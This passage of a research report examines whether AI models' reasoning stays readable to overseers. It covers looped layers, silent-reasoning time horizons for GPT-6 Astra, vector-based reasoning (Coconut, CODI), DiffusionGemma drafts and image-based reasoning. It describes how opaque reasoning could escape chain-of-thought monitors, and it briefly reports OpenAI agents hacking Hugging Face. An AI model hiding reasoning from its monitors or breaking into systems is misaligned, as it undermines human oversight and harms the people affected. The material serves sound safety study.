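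The rule deliberately counts a chain of thought as readable even if later reinforcement learning has made it nearly impossible to follow. Astra's description of sunlight on a desk would count too. So although low depth limits how much a model can do between tokens, it does not guarantee that the tokens contain anything useful.

### Recurrent depth in a model of 100 layers

Recurrent depth means running the same layers several times within one forward pass. Engineers also call a model that does this a looped transformer. Imagine a model with 100 layers that runs them all twice:

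1. The software turns the text into vectors, as usual.
2. The vectors pass through layers 1 to 100.
3. Instead of choosing a token, the software sends the resulting hidden states back to layer 1.
4. The hidden states pass through the same 100 layers again, and the layers do different things with them because the hidden states have changed.
5. The software uses the final hidden state to choose a token.

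A result formed at layer 60 therefore reaches layer 1 on the second run without appearing in the text.

Developers like looping because a model that runs 100 layers twice gets the depth of 200 layers while storing the weights of only 100. It still needs about as much computation as a model with 200 separate layers. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third run added little and made training slower and less stable. Ouro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times. Some designs let the number of runs vary from token to token, so an overseer would need to know the maximum.

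We can now compare versions of the 100-layer model by counting the layers on the longest path between readable tokens.

| Version | Calculation | Layers without a readable step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, answering at once | 1 × 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary, writing six tokens before the answer | 1 × 100 for each token | 100 |
| Layers looped twice | 2 × 100 | 200 |
| Six continuous thoughts before the answer | 6 × 100 + 100 | 700 |

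The model with continuous thoughts runs six forward passes to produce them and one more to produce the first token of the answer. The model that writes six tokens also runs seven forward passes, but a reader can check its output after each one. Counting elementary steps instead of layers would multiply all the figures by about the same amount, so the ratios would hardly change.

Looping and continuous thoughts can reach the same depth. If the looped model ran its layers seven times, it would also have a depth of 700. An overseer of a model that uses recurrent depth therefore needs to know how many times the layers run.

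### Measuring silent reasoning in human time

Depth shows how many steps a model has available, but not what it can achieve with them. Researchers measure that with the no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model solves half the time without writing any working.

*Think Fast*, a study from June 2026, tested this with more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. They included mathematics, logic puzzles, programming and questions about what other people believe. In most of the benchmarks, the model had to give its answer in a single token. The researchers had an estimate of how long each question would take a person, and used it to fit a curve:

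chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ˢ)

Here t is the time a human takes, H is the time horizon and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half. The researchers corrected the scores for lucky guesses and allowed for errors in the human times.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about 3 minutes by this method, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to just over an hour. Models are much better at some kinds of question than others, so the result depends heavily on which benchmarks the researchers include.

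The researchers later tested GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks, and it did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them. One test requires following a chain of lookups, like going from Dallas to Texas to Austin but longer. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten links, while GPT-5.5 scored 63% on the test. On a set of false-belief questions, Astra scored 99% and GPT-5.5 scored 59%. But Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are number grids with sums to satisfy.

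Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which made its time horizon hard to estimate. A test that a model passes almost perfectly shows that it can do tasks of that length, but not where it would start to fail. The researchers tried several ways round this, using the benchmarks with single-token answers:

| Treatment of the benchmarks | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 as they stand | 2.5 hours, with no reliable upper limit |
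| Ten imaginary benchmarks added, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours that Astra always fails | 19 minutes, probably between 8 minutes and 1 hour |
| Benchmarks with hardly any variation in the scores left out | 9 minutes |

The researchers' overall judgement was that the horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. That judgement depends on the imaginary benchmarks. If the researchers add only one, the estimate rises to about an hour, and if they add twenty, it falls to about 16 minutes. Nobody has tested the assumption that Astra would fail every task that takes a person two hours or more. If it could do some of them without writing, the estimate of 19 minutes would be too low. The 897 competition mathematics problems alone give a horizon of roughly 24 minutes, with an interval from 17 to 41, and this result does not need that assumption.

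UK AISI got similar figures from its own mathematics questions. Its test before Astra's release in September gave a horizon of about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that a model of Astra's general ability would be expected to reach only 5 to 9 minutes. In December, Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI reported that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these results, Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the earlier models was about 6 minutes.

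In September, UK AISI warned that its figure might be too high because of contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Contamination is especially hard to rule out in this kind of test, because the model writes no working that could show whether it remembered an answer. Researchers could use new problems, or alter old ones as Ullman did with the popcorn bag. Leaked mathematics questions would not explain why Astra also improved so much at lookups and false-belief questions, although those could have leaked too.

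A time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so even if the figures are right, they don't mean that Astra can reliably do 20 minutes of thinking in secret. On the fitted curve that gives 19 minutes, Astra reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of about a minute and a half. A model that had to get several silent judgements right in a row to avoid being caught would often fail. But a minute and a half is long enough for a person to notice an opportunity and decide whether to take it.

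How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how many dependent steps it needs. A person may spend 20 minutes trying possibilities one at a time, while a network can try many of them at once. In one experiment, *Think Fast* added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question. The numbers contained no information about the problem and gave the model no extra layers, but they gave it more positions at which to compute. This extra parallel computation helped Astra solve competition mathematics problems that people solve step by step, raising its score by about 12 percentage points.

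### The dispute over Astra's architecture

On 1 September 2026, the technology news outlet *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. Its source was an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development. The report said that the technique improved Astra's performance but would also make less of such models' thinking visible. It said this was not necessarily a serious problem in Astra, but that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

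*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people cannot read. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt mainly worried that OpenAI or its competitors would increase the recurrence until models did nearly all their reasoning in vectors. He had recently helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

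Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which came out in 2023. If we treat GPT-4 as the ordinary 100-layer model, Astra's depth could be up to 200, far below the 700 that six continuous thoughts would give. Pachocki also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting worse for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture.

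This reply reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad but then called the small increase in depth great news. However, Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. His figure would equally fit a model that runs its layers twice or one with twice as many ordinary layers. OpenAI gave Hashim no further details, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

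Other critics objected to the precedent, arguing that no company should give up any monitorability for performance because its competitors will then feel free to give up more. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, pointed out that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence. Adding another run through the layers is easier than building a new kind of model. But the developers of Nanbeige found that more runs caused problems in training, so increasing the recurrence may not be simple.

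Researchers also disagree about whether recurrence explains Astra's jump in silent reasoning. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the loss of monitorability to greater intelligence rather than the architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts this, because the jump was larger than earlier trends would predict. It also argues that Korbak's explanation would be more worrying if true, because developers can remove recurrence, but silent reasoning that comes with intelligence would increase with every better model.

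The available figures support OpenAI's explanation, though not decisively. Depth has at most doubled since GPT-4, while the silent time horizon seems to have grown several-fold since GPT-5.5 alone. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open models has risen slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. So models have probably become better at using the depth they have. But a modest increase in depth could have a large effect on some problems, for example by letting a model complete a chain of steps that was previously slightly too long for it. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to compare versions of the same model trained with and without the loop, and publish the results.

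### What increases silent reasoning

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how four parts of a model's development affect its controllability and its ability to reason without a chain of thought (no-CoT ability). The four parts were pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text; architecture; reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for good results; and training on data written by other models. The researchers found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve no-CoT ability, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability.

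The study measures pretraining quality by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The product is 1/16, the same as giving both tokens a probability of 1/4. The perplexity is therefore 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time.

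Learning to predict text better probably also makes a model better at silent reasoning, because people often write down results without showing how they got them. To predict the number after "which brings the total cost to", a model has to add up the costs within a forward pass. As it gets better at predicting such passages, it must be able to do more of this work without writing.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining later do better without a chain of thought. The post adds that architectural changes such as looping can increase this ability further. Newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, so the correlation alone does not prove that lower perplexity is the cause, but it agrees with OpenAI's findings.

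The finding about reinforcement learning fits Astra but not the models OpenAI reported on in March, so the effect may depend on the model or on what the training rewards. Developers might be able to avoid it once they understand the cause.

Developers will find the effect of better pretraining harder to avoid. They can choose not to loop a model's layers and can be careful about training on other models' text, but lowering perplexity is the aim of pretraining. OpenAI calls no-CoT ability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers make them more intelligent.

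## Models trained to reason in vectors

Developers can also train a model to pass its intermediate results from one forward pass to the next as vectors, so that it writes little or nothing before its answer. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known system of this kind, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They were partly inspired by the brain-imaging evidence that people's language areas do little during reasoning. They also argued that most words in a chain of thought are there only for fluency, though the model spends about as much computation on each one as on a word that requires planning.

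### Feeding the hidden state back

A continuous thought is the network's final hidden state, h, used directly as the next input without first being turned into a token:

- Ordinary chain of thought: next input = e(x), where x is a token chosen using the probabilities softmax(W × h)
- Continuous thought: next input = h

Here W is a grid of weights that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and e(x) is the vector for token x.

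Coconut answers a question as follows:

1. It reads the question and a marker that switches it to vector mode.
2. It runs the network and uses the final hidden state as the input at the next position.
3. It repeats this a fixed number of times, usually six.
4. The software inserts a marker that ends vector mode, and the model writes its answer in ordinary text.

If a model assigns similar probabilities to 30 and 40 as an intermediate result, it has to write one of them, whereas a hidden state can carry some information about both. Continuous thoughts also add to the model's opaque serial depth, as in the earlier 100-layer example.

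### Three ways to train the vectors

A model can learn to write out its reasoning by imitating worked solutions, but nobody knows what a correct vector looks like. Coconut gets round this by replacing the written steps gradually. One of its training problems asks what John pays per year to have his grass cut, given how fast it grows and the price of a cut. The training goes through these stages:

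- Start: 4 − 2 = 2; 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4; 12 ÷ 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer
- Stage 1: two vectors; 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4; 12 ÷ 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer
- Stage 2: four vectors; 12 ÷ 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer
- Stage 3: six vectors; 100 × 3 = 300; answer
- Final stage: six vectors; answer

The model is graded only on the remaining text, so training favours vectors that help predict the later steps, whether or not those vectors describe the deleted steps. The gradual schedule was essential. A model that Hao and colleagues trained only on the final stage solved 14.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, no better than the 16.5% solved by a model trained to answer immediately.

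Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a form of self-teaching. The same model works on each problem in two ways. As the teacher, it learns to write out the steps. As the student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. Training reduces a combination of three errors:

total error = α × teacher's error + β × student's error + γ × mismatch

The weights α, β and γ set how much each error counts. The mismatch is the difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". By that point the teacher has processed its own written steps, so its hidden states reflect them. The student learns to produce similar states without the text. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, CODI solved 43.7% of the problems, compared with 24.5% without the mismatch term.

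Neither method's training specifies which vector should represent which step. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIM-CoT* that this can make training collapse. When they gave Coconut a fifth vector, its accuracy dropped to 12.5%. The vectors had become nearly identical and mostly represented numbers, with hardly any information about whether to add or subtract them. SIM-CoT adds a helper network during training that receives one vector at a time and tries to write out the matching step. If it fails, training adjusts both the helper and the main model. The finished model runs without the helper, though researchers can keep it to translate the vectors. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) extends this kind of supervision to blocks of vectors that looped layers produce in parallel.

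Wei and colleagues compared the methods on the same school mathematics problems:

| Model | Answers at once | Coconut | CODI | Best result with SIM-CoT | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 19.1% | 36.6% | 42.0% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8% | 33.2% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3% | not tested | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | not tested | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

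Vectors beat written steps only on the smallest model and trailed by 8 to 9 percentage points on the two largest. Vectors did better on three other sets of arithmetic problems, where the 8B model averaged 65.2% with vectors and 62.6% with written steps. Hao and colleagues also saw Coconut's advantage over answering immediately shrink on larger models. They suggest that these models' extensive training on language makes it harder for them to switch to vectors.

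Even the largest of these models is small by the standards of 2026. The written steps were also only about 25 tokens of bare equations, far shorter than the chains of thought of leading models. The results are therefore little evidence of whether vectors could compete with text in a large model. Developers have a reason to keep trying, because vectors are faster. On the 1B model, CODI took 0.27 seconds per problem, compared with 0.73 seconds for written steps.

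### The claim that vectors explore several paths at once

Coconut's most striking result came from ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts about made-up categories, such as "Every terpus is a brimpus" and "Every brimpus is a lempus", and asks something like whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The model has to find a chain of facts that leads from Tom to one of the two, among many that lead to neither. GPT-2 got 77.5% right with written steps and 97.0% with Coconut.

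Hao and colleagues' explanation was that a written chain has to commit to one path at a time, while a vector can keep several open. To test this, they interrupted Coconut after one or two vectors, made it continue in words, and recorded how likely it was to name each category next. In one puzzle, the most likely category was "lempus" after one vector (probability 0.33) and "rorpus" after two (0.87). But "rorpus" follows from "grimpus", another first-step option, and not from "lempus", so the model did not seem to have committed to "lempus". This resembles breadth-first search, in which a program explores all paths to a depth of one step, then two, and so on.

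If this is right, there would be no single line of argument for an overseer to follow. However, a comparison in Hao and colleagues' own experiments casts doubt on the idea of parallel search. They put the model through the same gradual training but replaced the vectors with a fixed learned token, which adds positions for computing but passes no results back to the first layer. This model scored 96.6% on ProsQA. A model trained the same way with nothing in place of the deleted steps scored 95.5%. On the school mathematics problems, these two versions scored 24.1% and 21.6%, while Coconut scored 34.1%. So feeding the hidden state back helped with arithmetic but made little difference on the puzzles that were supposed to show parallel search.

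*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) found that the search pattern also appears in the version with fixed tokens. As the number of tokens rises, that model also shifts its probability towards categories on the right path. When the researchers kept Coconut's feedback but mixed up its training stages, GPT-2 instead gave the right path less probability with each vector. The pattern therefore seems to come from the training schedule more than from the vectors.

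An ordinary GPT-2 with no training on the puzzles did not show the search pattern. It did pay a lot of attention to the positions where the vectors go, which is another supposed sign of reasoning. That attention alone is therefore not evidence that a model is reasoning there.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the vectors from the trained GPT-2 models and tested them again:

| Version | Logic puzzles, intact | Logic puzzles, removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, removed |
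|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Fixed tokens in place of vectors | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut solves the logic puzzles just as well without vectors, so it does not need them for that task. But on arithmetic, both Coconut and CODI do much worse without their vectors. The version with mixed stages does better without them, perhaps because its training also taught it to write out the steps when it has no vectors.

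Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, reached the same conclusion about the puzzles by cutting the reasoning short. Coconut and CODI rarely needed any of their vectors to arrive at an answer, while models that wrote out their steps needed between 47% and 98% of those steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained single models that could answer immediately, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning in vectors, so that all three modes had the same training. On the logic puzzles, the advantage of reasoning in vectors over answering immediately almost disappeared.

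This is good evidence against the original explanation of Coconut's success on these puzzles. Vectors might still be able to hold several paths, and Hao and colleagues cite theoretical work in which continuous thoughts solve some search problems more efficiently by doing so. That work proves that a network could work this way, but not that training produces one that does.

### Readable steps in arithmetic

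For arithmetic, where the vectors do matter, researchers have found familiar intermediate results in them. The usual tool is the logit lens, which treats a vector as if the model were about to choose a token and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. A written solution for the total time would be 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The top tokens in Coconut's vectors include 30, then 40, then 70.

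Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for such solutions automatically. Depending on the model, they found a complete known solution in 65% to 93% of the problems it had answered correctly. They counted a solution as complete even if some of the numbers it used appeared only in the question. Without that allowance, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models, whose vectors mostly represented results rather than the numbers used to calculate them. The search found solutions to unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so its results were not just chance matches.

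They then tried to recover steps without knowing the solution in advance. Their program guessed which calculation a vector represented, changed one of the numbers in the question, and checked whether the vector's top number changed to match. For example, changing the number of crosswords Carmen solved to four should change the 30 to 40. For Coconut on GPT-2, the program confirmed a full line of reasoning in 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three checks, and in 67% when each step had to pass all three. It succeeded much less often when the model's answer was wrong.

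These checks show that the vector changes with the calculation, but not that the answer depends on the vector. Changing the question also changes everything else the model computes, and the answer could come from that instead.

Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, changed the vectors themselves. They used a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B, and problems with two intermediate values. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and each member then recruits 2 more people:

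3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24.

The third of the six vectors represented the 8, and the fifth represented the 16. When the researchers replaced these vectors with averages taken from other problems, accuracy fell only if those problems had different intermediate values.

The researchers could also predict which wrong answer the model should give. If the replacement for the fifth vector comes from problems where the second value was 20, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than without the change or with a random vector, though still not very often. It could still read the question, and it can solve some of these problems from the question alone. When the researchers blurred the numbers in the question, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on intact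 problems. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well.

### Why the studies disagree

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, call the vectors faithful encodings of reasoning steps, which seems to contradict Aswal and colleagues. They found that a simple mathematical transformation could turn the vectors into close matches for the hidden states of a model that writes its steps. But removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, and transplanting them from one problem into another changed only 2.5%, compared with 95.0% for transplanting written reasoning. Nudging a vector in a direction chosen to favour the correct answer could change more than a fifth of answers. This shows that the vector can influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the vector normally contains a step towards it.

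Much of the disagreement goes away once we ask separately whether a step is readable in a vector and whether the model uses it. Researchers who look for readable steps in arithmetic will mostly find them, while removing the vectors from a model that solves logic puzzles makes little difference. Both findings can be right, but neither is enough to draw a general conclusion about reasoning in vectors.

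The vectors may also be readable because of how the models were trained. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT all learn from written solutions, and SIM-CoT's training directly rewards vectors from which its helper can reconstruct the text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn, as do Cywinski and colleagues, that models that learn to use vectors without written examples may be much harder to read.

The logit lens may miss information even in today's models. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out the kinds of intermediate results that they had decoded from CODI's vectors. It solved about 34% to 36% of problems, compared with 43.7% for CODI. CODI may have done better because its vectors contain useful information missing from the decoded results, or because its training was better.

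### A model that revises a whole passage

DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, uses vectors differently. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all together, usually 12 to 16 times, instead of writing one token at a time. After each revision, it keeps the tokens predicted with high confidence and randomises the rest. Once the block is finished, it starts another if more text is needed.

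Along with the draft, the model passes a vector for each position to the next revision. This vector is an average of all the token vectors in the vocabulary, weighted by how likely the model thinks each token is. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, the vector is

0.6 × e(cat) + 0.4 × e(dog).

The draft shows at most one of these words, but the model can use both. The mixed vector would fail Sheffield and colleagues' strict readability test.

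Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, measured how much the model's opaque serial depth depends on whether people can read the information passed between revisions. If nobody can, the depth is up to 608,016 steps, or 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the ordinary model it is based on. That figure assumes the maximum of 48 revisions and would be about a third as large in normal use. If that information is readable, the depth falls to 23,571 steps, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

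To find out which figure applies, the researchers limited the vectors to tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so it did not need the information that was removed. More than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the final text. The lower figure is therefore more accurate for this model. On Guan and colleagues' tests, monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma still writes long answers as many blocks in order.

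Within a block, though, the order of the words can mislead a reader. The researchers asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told the model to answer before explaining. The model first drafted the answer as 9, then changed it to 8, which is correct, as it filled in the explanation below. Someone who saw only the final text might think the model settled on the answer before working out the explanation, when it had used the explanation to correct the answer.

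A step the model needed can also disappear completely from the final text. In another task, the model had to continue a number sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, worked out the later numbers, and only then replaced the 3 with "Gold". An overseer would have to save the drafts to see the original digit.

### Changing a vector and predicting the answer

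If a vector holds a reasoning step, researchers should be able to predict how changing the vector will change the answer. The fifth vector in Cywinski and colleagues' model represents 16, and at least some of the time, replacing it with a vector for another number shifts the answer towards the one that number implies. Coconut's vectors have not passed this test on the logic puzzles. When Aswal and colleagues gave the model a different puzzle but inserted the vectors from the original one, its answers did not move back towards the original answer.

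Simply removing a vector is a weaker test. With Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B, removing the vectors cut arithmetic accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%, but inserting one problem's vectors into another had almost no effect on the answer. The model seems to need something in those positions, but we have no evidence that it reads the problem's steps there. Aswal and colleagues note that removing a vector can also understate its influence, because the model may then solve the problem another way. They therefore treat influence as a matter of degree. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a study of Coconut and CODI on models of up to 4 billion parameters, likewise found that influence is spread unevenly across the vectors.

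The same test would work for the 3 that Engels and colleagues saw vanish from DiffusionGemma's drafts. If someone changed the 3 to a 5 halfway through drafting and the next number in the sequence rose by 2, that would show that the model was using that number in its calculation. Such predictions are easy to make for arithmetic because we know what each step should be. For a model deciding whether to mislead a user, researchers would first have to work out what the steps might be.

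## Models that reason with images

Some models produce intermediate steps that people can look at, unlike Coconut, whose vectors are just lists of numbers to an overseer. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, could crop and enlarge parts of a photograph while answering a question about it. Other models draw new pictures between sentences, and video generators can show a whole solution being carried out. An overseer can inspect all of these if the developer shows them. Latent visual tokens are harder to oversee because they are vectors that a model learns to produce in place of a picture, so nobody sees the picture.

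### Crops that may not affect the answer

A model that enlarges part of a photo and then answers seems to have looked more closely. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, checked this in six open models. They compared each model's accuracy with and without zooming, then gave it crops from the wrong part of the photo whenever it asked to zoom. These are the results for four of the models on V*, a test of finding small details in large photos:

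| Model | Without zooming | With zooming | With wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

DeepEyes and Thyme did about as well with the wrong crops as with the right ones. The other two models did much worse with the wrong crops, but the size of their drops overstates how much they rely on the crops. Mini-o3 often detected that it had received the wrong crop and kept requesting another. It reached the limit on requests in 84.8% of runs. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it did better, but still much worse than with the right crops.

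They also measured the effect of single crops, by how far each one increased the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the likeliest wrong one:

contribution of the crop = increase after the real crop − increase after a random crop

For DeepEyes, the gap grew by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, so the crop's content contributed only 0.053. Just asking for a crop seems to have made the model more confident. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the effect came from the crop's content.

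*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports that DeepEyes stated or implied an answer before seeing its first crop on 88.0% of questions, and kept that answer in 95.2% of those cases. Another model, PixelReasoner, did this on only 21.8% of questions, but it also often answered as if the object were in a crop that did not contain it, so early commitment can't fully explain this error.

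Outsiders can't measure the effect of individual crops in closed models such as o3, because that requires the model's token probabilities and a way to swap the images. Only the developers could find out how much the leading commercial models use the crops they make.

### Drawings, videos and puzzles

In *MENTISOCULI*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can solve problems by making and changing pictures. They designed five kinds of puzzle that are awkward to describe in words, including folding paper, fitting shapes into an outline and moving cars out of the way in a crowded car park. Each kind had five levels of difficulty, based on the number of steps in the solution.

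No way of reasoning with pictures reliably beat reasoning in text. The version of Google's Gemini 3 that drew pictures as it reasoned often did worse than the version that only wrote. On the car park puzzle, the video generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 never did better than chance, even with lenient scoring. But when the researchers gave Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 the positions, sizes and angles of the cars as numbers, both did about as well as people. They could plan, so their difficulty was in working with the picture.

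To test whether bad drawing was to blame, the researchers replaced the models' pictures with correct ones. This greatly improved their performance at fitting shapes into an outline. In the two folding tasks, it raised the drawing models' scores only to the level of their text-only versions, and in other tasks the models still did not reliably beat chance. The models were therefore bad at using pictures as well as at drawing them.

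More importantly for oversight, the researchers worked out which moves a model had made in its pictures and compared them with the moves it gave in its text. Even at the easiest level, about half of the puzzles a model solved were solved only in the pictures or only in the text. An overseer who watched the pictures could have seen a correct solution and then received a wrong answer, or the reverse.

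The scores are out of date because developers have since released stronger models, but comparing pictures with text is still a useful test. Better text reasoning did not fix the mismatch between the two. Gemini 3's drawing version solved nearly twice as many puzzles in text as Gemini 2.5's, but its pictures and text disagreed on a larger share of them.

Intermediate images seem to matter more when the final answer is also an image. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports that deleting an intermediate image or covering it with noise harmed the final image more than deleting or contradicting the accompanying text did.

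The study also found that image and video generators often start with several possible solutions, sometimes overlaid on one another, and gradually settle on one. These generators begin with noise and refine it repeatedly, so the frames of a finished video follow the order of events in the scene, not the order in which the model worked them out. As with DiffusionGemma's drafts, an overseer would have to save the unfinished versions to see the rejected solutions.

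### How Mirage learns to produce latent visual tokens

Generating images or video is slow and expensive. Zeller and colleagues paid $3.20 for each Veo video, more than 60,000 times the cost of a text answer from Gemini 2.5. In *Machine Mental Imagery*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Mirage to produce a few vectors instead of a picture where one would be useful. As in Coconut, the model's final hidden state becomes its next input, but Mirage's training ties these vectors to images.

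One of its tasks is to plan a route across a map with obstacles. The training works like this:

1. Researchers prepare a helper image, which in this case is the map with the correct route drawn in red arrows.
2. A larger model receives the question, the right answer and the helper image, and writes a solution that refers to the image partway through.
3. The model being trained turns the helper image into many vectors, one for each small patch. Software averages these into four target vectors.
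4. The model learns to write the first part of the solution, produce four vectors similar to the targets, and write the rest.
5. The researchers stop comparing its vectors with the targets. The model now uses its own vectors, and training grades only the text.
6. In reinforcement learning, the model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for the right format.

In step 4, training reduces

total error = visual error + 0.1 × text error,

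where the visual error shrinks as the model's vectors point in more nearly the same direction as the targets. From step 5 onwards, nothing requires the vectors to resemble an image. Yang and colleagues found that they stayed closer to the model's image vectors than to its word vectors, though slightly outside the image cluster.

Both supervised stages helped. Mirage solved 58% of the route-planning problems before reinforcement learning, compared with 52% without step 4 and 21% without step 5. But a model that received the helper image solved nearly all of them after training, so Mirage's vectors were much less useful than the image itself.

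### Monet and Mull-Tokens

Averaging patches can blur details that matter. *Monet* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training the vectors on what they help the model write. During part of the training, the vectors have access to the helper image but the words after them do not, so information from the image can reach the words only through the vectors. At the important words, the model learns to match the hidden states of a copy that has direct access to the image. It then learns to produce similar vectors without a helper image.

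Ordinary reinforcement learning makes tokens from successful answers more probable, but a vector has no probability to increase. Monet's method treats each vector as if the model had drawn it at random from a bell curve around the vector it would produce now. It scores the old vector by

exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²),

where d is the distance between the old and new vectors and σ is the width of the curve. If the old vector led to a right answer, training pulls the new one towards it.

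*Mull-Tokens* (Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler design that adds a fixed number of placeholder tokens, usually 20, after the question. At first, each placeholder's hidden state is trained to predict a word or match an image from a worked solution. Later training grades only the answer, so the model can use the placeholders for anything that helps. The model processes all the placeholders in parallel and feeds nothing back to the first layer, so they do not add to its opaque serial depth the way Mirage's vectors do.

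All three systems start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL. A fair test of the tokens compares each system with the best version that had similar training but no latent tokens:

| System and test | Best version without latent tokens | With latent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage, route planning | 72% | 76% |
| Monet, V* | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| Monet, everyday scenes and charts | 52.4% | 55.5% |
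| Mull-Tokens, average of four spatial tests | 50.9% | 54.0% |

The gains are modest. On V*, Monet improved on the untrained model by almost 7 percentage points, but more than 5 of those came from ordinary training on the same examples. The route-planning figures are for versions that write no reasoning, because written reasoning made both worse at that task.

Ray and colleagues tested whether the placeholders only give the model extra room to compute. On one set of spatial questions, accuracy was 67.3% when the placeholders had no early training, 71.3% when they had been trained on text and 77.7% when they had been trained on text and images, so what they learned mattered. On another set, adding images to the early training raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. Ray and colleagues say the placeholders cannot be turned directly into anything people can read, though the model can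 write an explanation after using them.

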